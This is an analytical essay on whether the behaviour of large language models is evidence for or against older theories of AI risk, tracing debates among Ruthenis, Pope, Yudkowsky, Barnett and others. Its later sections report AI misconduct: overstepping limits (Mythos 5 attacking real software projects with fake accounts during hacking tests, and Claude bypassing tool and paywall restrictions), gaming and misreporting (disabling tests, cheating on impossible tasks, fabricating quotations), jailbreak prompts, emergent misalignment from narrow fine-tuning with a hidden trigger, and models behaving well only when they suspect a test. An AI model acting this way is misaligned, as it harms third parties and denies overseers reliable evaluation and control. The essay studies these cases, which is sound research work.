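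Imitation may still be enough for LLMs. Byrnes takes no position on this because he doesn't expect LLMs to become generally intelligent. Soares had already given a reason to doubt that it is. If developers trained an AI to think just as the mathematician John von Neumann would, it might reason, as he would in its place, that it clearly isn't human and that strange creatures are trying to use it, and then ask itself what it really wants. The same habits of thought could lead to quite different results in a mind with different motives.

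Byrnes's account can be tested. Since 2024 the leading developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning to the training of LLMs, rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics and for programs that work. If LLMs behave well because of imitation, they should become more ruthless as reinforcement learning comes to outweigh it, unless developers find a way to compensate.

### Ruthenis's reversal

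In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis accepted much of what the optimists said about LLMs but drew the opposite conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI as generally capable as a person. Ruthenis argues that the older theory concerns systems that can model the world and plan as people do, but with more power and different values. The only known examples of such planners are humans, alone or in groups, and humans deceive one another and fight viciously over small differences in values.

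Ruthenis and the optimists agree that LLMs lack dangerous goal-directed reasoning, in which a system plans how to achieve a goal and hides the plan from anyone who might object. The optimists believe LLMs are on the way to general intelligence, so they conclude that general intelligence doesn't need such reasoning. Ruthenis believes general intelligence does need it, and so concludes that LLMs aren't on the way there.

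On this view, the good behaviour of LLMs is not evidence against the older theory, but the view also commits Ruthenis to a forecast about their abilities. Ruthenis predicts that developers could make LLMs a thousand times larger without danger, but that the models would never autonomously invent whole new fields of science. The properties that make LLMs safe also limit their abilities, so removing the limit would make them unsafe. Ruthenis worries about a researcher who rightly concludes that LLMs are safe, later makes what looks like a small improvement to the design, and still thinks of the result as just another LLM.

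Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, objected that Ruthenis seemed very sure how future AI would work inside. He argued that people who speculate about superintelligent planners should have to justify doing so, just as optimists have to justify learning from LLMs. Ruthenis answered that the older theory generalises from humans. Turner replied that one could also generalise from the fact that humans tend to care about each other and haven't destroyed the world. He said an analogy is reliable only if the same causes are at work in both cases. For example, engineers can simulate a spring with an electrical circuit because roughly the same equations govern both.

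Turner's rule is good, and it applies to optimists too. A finding about how gradient descent changes networks should carry over to any AI trained that way, but a chatbot's politeness will carry over only if its cause is still present in the later system. Ruthenis accepts that we can learn something about training methods from LLMs, and admitted that the post's title might be inaccurate and was partly clickbait. But Ruthenis thinks the two sides have about equally good evidence until there is an AGI to examine or a rigorous theory of one. Ruthenis also wanted developers to prove that a larger or altered model isn't dangerous before they test it. Turner thought this standard far too high, although he put the risk of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%.

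Other commenters raised a possibility to which Ruthenis had given little weight. An LLM produces each word, or piece of a word, in a single pass through the network. It might be too weak to plot within one pass but still able to solve hard problems by writing out its reasoning step by step, where people could read it. One commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development without being able to do serious planning out of sight, and another thought this much more likely. A third warned that the usual training would reward models for concealing some of their reasoning, and that new designs might soon stop using readable text for it. Ruthenis thought that making a model generally intelligent through written reasoning would probably take so much computing power that someone would find a better design first.

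### How far LLMs should move an estimate

One critic in the same discussion thought "nearly no data" was much too strong, and tried to say how much data there was. This commenter thought the important question was how much dangerous goal-directed reasoning an AI needs to reach a given level of ability. It might have turned out that anything as useful as an LLM had to be as wilful as a chimpanzee, which will mostly work only for treats. Suppose people feared an alien invasion, and scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee but would happily summarise novels and follow instructions. The commenter thought this ought to be somewhat reassuring.

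Ruthenis disagreed, giving the example of a tribe that raises a stray puppy from a nearby city and finds it loyal, while the city's ruler is already planning to wipe the tribe out. The commenter replied that what mattered was not friendliness but that LLMs do difficult intellectual work, which a puppy can't, without apparent drives of their own. The commenter would have been far more frightened if GPT-4 had written code because it loved its user.

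The commenter put the likelihood ratio at 1.5:1 or 2:1 against the view that big advances in science require dangerous reasoning. As an illustration, take someone who is 90% sure of that view. Their odds of 9 to 1 fall to 6 to 1 with the weaker evidence and 4.5 to 1 with the stronger:

| Strength of the evidence against the view | Starting at 90% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5:1 | 86% | 40% |
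| 2:1 | 82% | 33% |
| 171:1 | 5% | 0.6% |

Someone who began at 90% would still be quite sure. Getting down to 5% would take eight independent pieces of evidence at 2:1, or thirteen at 1.5:1. They would then have given up only one reason for expecting a disaster, since an AI might turn out dangerous even if scientific work didn't require it to be.

The commenter thought people should revise their estimates a little with each new system, and by more as systems come closer to general intelligence. On this view, AlphaGo was slightly bad news and GPT-2 was slightly good news. Someone with a well-supported theory of which abilities require dangerous reasoning could make smaller revisions, but the commenter didn't think anyone had such a theory. This seems the most sensible position in the exchange. Ruthenis can treat harmless LLMs as irrelevant only if it is nearly certain that LLMs will stay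 limited, and that claim could itself be tested.

### The test Ruthenis accepted

A commenter asked what would change Ruthenis's mind and mentioned that DeepMind had recently used AI to discover 2.2 million new crystals. Ruthenis wasn't impressed by discoveries in which people choose the problem and pick out the useful results. Ruthenis argued that trillions of people could eventually find important proofs in randomly generated text, but they would deserve the credit rather than the text generator.

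Ruthenis described a harder test. Someone gives an AI a practical goal, such as writing analytical software, and along the way the AI meets an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognises the problem without inventing a false solution, develops new theory, and handles further problems as they come up. By the end it has developed several layers of new concepts, each building on the last, and the software works about as well as a human programmer's would. AI would have to do this often, with little help, and in most fields. If a system relevantly similar to current models could do it and stayed as safe as an LLM, Ruthenis would count that as significant evidence against the theory. Another commenter objected that very few people could pass, and Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high.

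AI has since achieved much of the mathematical part. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Within two months, OpenAI had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. It used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and spent less than $2,000 on each problem (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). OpenAI also released versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

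These results are hard to reconcile with the forecast that LLMs would never do anything very interesting. Ruthenis's story about random text doesn't explain them, because the cost was low and a computer could do the checking. But people picked the ten problems, whereas the test calls for an AI that finds an unsolved problem while doing other work. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success, so the ten don't show how widely the ability extends. People also steered the model in another result from that summer. Anthropic spent $100,000 having its Claude Mythos Preview model look for weaknesses in cryptography, and the prompts included a reminder that "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Proving an old conjecture is also further from what Ruthenis had in mind than inventing concepts that other mathematicians want to use.

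The test also requires the system to resemble the LLMs of 2023, which is harder to judge. Models like Astra descend from those LLMs, but developers have published little about which parts of the newer training produce which behaviour. An optimist can say that the approach is basically the same and that Ruthenis underestimated it. Ruthenis could reply that reinforcement learning was the small improvement that removes the limit. If so, the post's argument implies that the new models are capable of the hidden, goal-directed plotting that LLMs were supposed to lack. Their conduct, including the misconduct that developers have begun to report, would then be evidence about the systems the older theory describes.

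## Which observations count, and for which side

By late 2026 people had far more model behaviour to argue about than Pope and Belrose had in 2023, and less of it was reassuring. Few people had written down forecasts, so much of the argument has been about what the older theory implied before anyone knew how language models would turn out.

### Knowing and caring

Pope and Belrose say in *AI is easy to control* that it will be easy to instil human values in an AI, even one that thinks too fast for people to supervise directly (the passage is quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*). Soares took part of their case to be that an AI will easily work out what people want. He agreed with this in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* and said that nobody had ever disputed it. The hard part, in his view, is making the AI care. He expects an AI to care about things that match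 what people want while the AI's abilities are narrow, but diverge from it later.

Pope answered that he and Belrose had instead meant that human values are easier for a network to "hook up to decision making" than other things it might base its decisions on. As AI becomes more capable, they argued, it should therefore become aligned before any single system can destroy civilisation.

Language models have confirmed the part of this claim about learning. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions while it was still far from being able to cause much destruction. The part about decisions is harder to check, because training often rewards several things at once. Sam Marks imagined an AI that knows its overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. If button presses and happiness always occur together in training, the AI could come to value either one, and Marks didn't think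 it was obvious which. An AI that valued button presses might later find a way to press the button without making anyone happy.

Yudkowsky said on the podcast that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with "our basic notions of morality". His example of a difficult task was getting an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replied that nobody could raise a human to care only about duplicating a strawberry either. Networks most easily learn behaviour that has many examples, and human text is full of people acting on human values. Yudkowsky's remark makes well-mannered chatbots weaker evidence against him, but he made it after ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't show that he expected such chatbots beforehand.

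### The argument over what MIRI expected

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reexamined earlier writing by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he argued that they had also expected trouble with a task in between, producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer.

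His evidence included a story by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares had used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. In 2010, when someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early.

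Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. The complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and it is hard to get even something simple into them reliably. He argued that better predictions help with this only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He conceded that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, so the old essays didn't spell out the difference between predicting human values and preferring them.

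Barnett protested that he had explicitly denied holding the view Yudkowsky attacked. He accepted another commenter's summary of his point, that a programmer can now specify human values very briefly by telling an AI to ask GPT what is good. A critic answered that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask would be just as brief, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't understand the situation, whereas a language model's grasp of human values could be part of the AI itself.

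One commenter made the more technical objection that as an AI learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify, including harmful ones, so what matters is whether human values have become easier to specify *relative to* harmful goals. The commenter did see one hopeful sign in LLMs, because plain prediction might be an especially simple goal for training to produce, but thought that whether it is simpler than a deceptive goal "could go either way".

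Barnett's evidence that GPT-4 did what people meant should have made people more hopeful if they had expected AI to misunderstand instructions until just before it became superintelligent. It is much weaker evidence against someone who always worried about whether AI would care what people want. But one commenter asked Yudkowsky how he could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. If nothing a present model does could answer that question, then a pessimist can't use "it doesn't really care" as evidence either.

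### Good manners and jailbreaks

Chatbots usually behave as their developers intend, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the rules. One popular prompt, "Do Anything Now", had reached version 11 by the time Pope wrote about it in 2023. He doesn't count jailbreaks as failed alignment. If a developer trains a model never to insult people and a user then writes a prompt to make it insult someone, the model generally follows whichever influence came last. In his view, people control the model throughout, but different people at different times. Concluding from this that AI is inherently hard to control would be like watching table tennis and deciding that the ball has an inner tendency to turn round. He also thought that each of OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4 was more robustly aligned than the one before.

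Marks objected that if a developer wants a model never to say anything racist, and a little pressure from a user makes it do so, the developer has failed to align it, even if the user has succeeded. Marks suspected that this happens partly because the model retains a drive from the first stage of training to continue text plausibly. Someone defending Pope and Belrose replied that a jailbreak still needs a human to carry it out.

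That reply seems right about rebellion. We learn little about whether an AI would turn on people by itself from a model that misbehaves because a user tricked it. But Marks is right about reliability, since a jailbreak shows that the model learned a rule in training that fails on unusual inputs. Pessimists who distrust good behaviour in familiar conditions expected such failures, but many people who had worked with neural networks did too, so the failures don't favour the pessimists by much.

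In late 2025 the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that alignment was basically happening by default. Developers had applied more and more reinforcement learning, which the older theory treats as dangerous, and the models had mostly become better at doing what developers intended. Some of the best-known examples of dishonesty also looked to Garriga-Alonso like misguided obedience. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader under pressure from its managers made an illegal insider trade. The rate of such trades fell almost to zero when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged them and rose almost to 100% when the instructions encouraged them. Nobody had seen models plotting to take over the world in their written reasoning, either. Jailbreaks were a weaker part of the case, because tests at the research group FAR AI found that larger models weren't consistently harder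 to trick without specific safety training.

Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, also argues that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK", because new models need so much capital that none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly says that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models.

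The first objection came from a commenter who said that models lied to them every day, inventing quotations and disabling software tests while pretending to have solved the problem. The commenter shared a conversation in which ChatGPT made up passages from a scanned document it couldn't read, and kept inventing more when pressed for real ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, got a similar failure, and called it "a bit of an update", though more about reliability than malice. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when prompted to say if a task was unreasonable. These cases look more like a model producing what would earn a good score, which was Marks's worry about the button, than like a long-term plot.

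### Bad training that spreads

Neither side seems to have predicted the next result, first reported in 2025. Researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and suggesting that a woman who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On selected questions it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

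The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Neither training on secure code nor training a model to accept harmful requests had this effect. The effect also disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem. The effect also appeared in a model that hadn't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that training isn't necessary for it.

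In a post that thezvi reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Yudkowsky did call this "possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far", and said he wouldn't have predicted it. He thought it suggested that a model's good qualities, from secure programming to decency, had become linked, so that changing one changes the others. Developers might then be able to push AI further, and get more useful work out of it in fields such as biotechnology, before it turned on them. He didn't think the link would last in a superintelligence, which he expected to separate its abilities from its preferences, and he warned people not to overstate "tiny little signs of hope".

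Alex Turner thought the finding was bad news. He had already counted the ease of making helpful models as a reason for optimism, so the new information for him was that a little narrow training could have wide and unexpected effects. It also suggested that the first, most expensive stage of training does more to determine a model's values, which would make mistakes more expensive to correct. Pope said it is hard to notice side effects of training that "you didn't know you should be looking for", and that this was partly why he was working on a way to detect changes in behaviour by comparing two models.

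Yudkowsky and Turner can both be following the odds rule here, because they started from different expectations. The result doesn't bear much on scheming, since the models were openly and rather stupidly evil and pursued no plan. It bears more on Pope's advice not to reward an AI for bad actions. That advice still holds, but a developer who accidentally breaks it in one small area may do damage in many others.

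### Agents that break the rules

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the hacking safeguards used in Anthropic's public models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) describes this as an attempted supply-chain attack. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

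Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic had found much the same in September, when it studied other incidents from cybersecurity exercises. When it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. But in those incidents the model kept to its assigned task, never hid what it had done, and sometimes tried to stop.

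A second review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

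The AISI replays are some of the best evidence so far on whether a model that knows an action is harmful also cares about the harm. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt people, and it often went ahead anyway. Its conduct also resembles the flooding broom. In 2024 Barnett restated his case, saying that LLMs usually do what users mean and don't pursue an instruction to a harmful extreme, which people around 2015 had feared AI would do. A model that attacks a stranger's software project to finish an exercise is doing something close to what they feared. But AISI had asked Mythos 5 to hack, and a schemer with distant aims would be unlikely to expose itself for the sake of a test. The incident supports the older worry about single-minded pursuit of a goal much more than the worry about hidden goals.

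Anyone who became more hopeful because chatbots were polite should now become somewhat less hopeful, unless they had predicted misconduct like this. If politeness had lowered someone's estimate of disaster from 50% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1, then misconduct that was equally strong evidence would raise it back to 50%. Likewise, a pessimist who dismissed polite chatbots because present models are too unlike future AI can't treat Mythos 5 as confirmation without explaining why it is more relevant. Ruthenis could point to the newer reinforcement learning, but then good behaviour by the same kind of model would also have to count.

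### When a model suspects a test

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Pope would expect this kind of improvement, since he predicted in 2023 that new capabilities would not completely break existing alignment methods and that the remaining problems would be ordinary engineering.

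A model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Suppose, in an invented example, that a safe model passes a test 97% of the time and an unsafe one passes 61% of the time when it believes the situation is real. A safe model is then about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. But if the unsafe model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, it will pass about 96% of the time. The ratio then falls to 1.01, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

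Test awareness can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a model might attack only because it believes the people it would harm aren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Their results support this, because Mythos 5 had poor reasons for believing it was in a simulation, and it often attacked in cases where it said the harm would be real.

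XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. The improvement is good evidence for Pope's forecast if it comes from training, but if it comes from awareness of the evaluation, the models are doing what the older theory warned about, even if they have no hidden aims. Records of models' ordinary work, where they have less reason to suspect a test, would help settle this.
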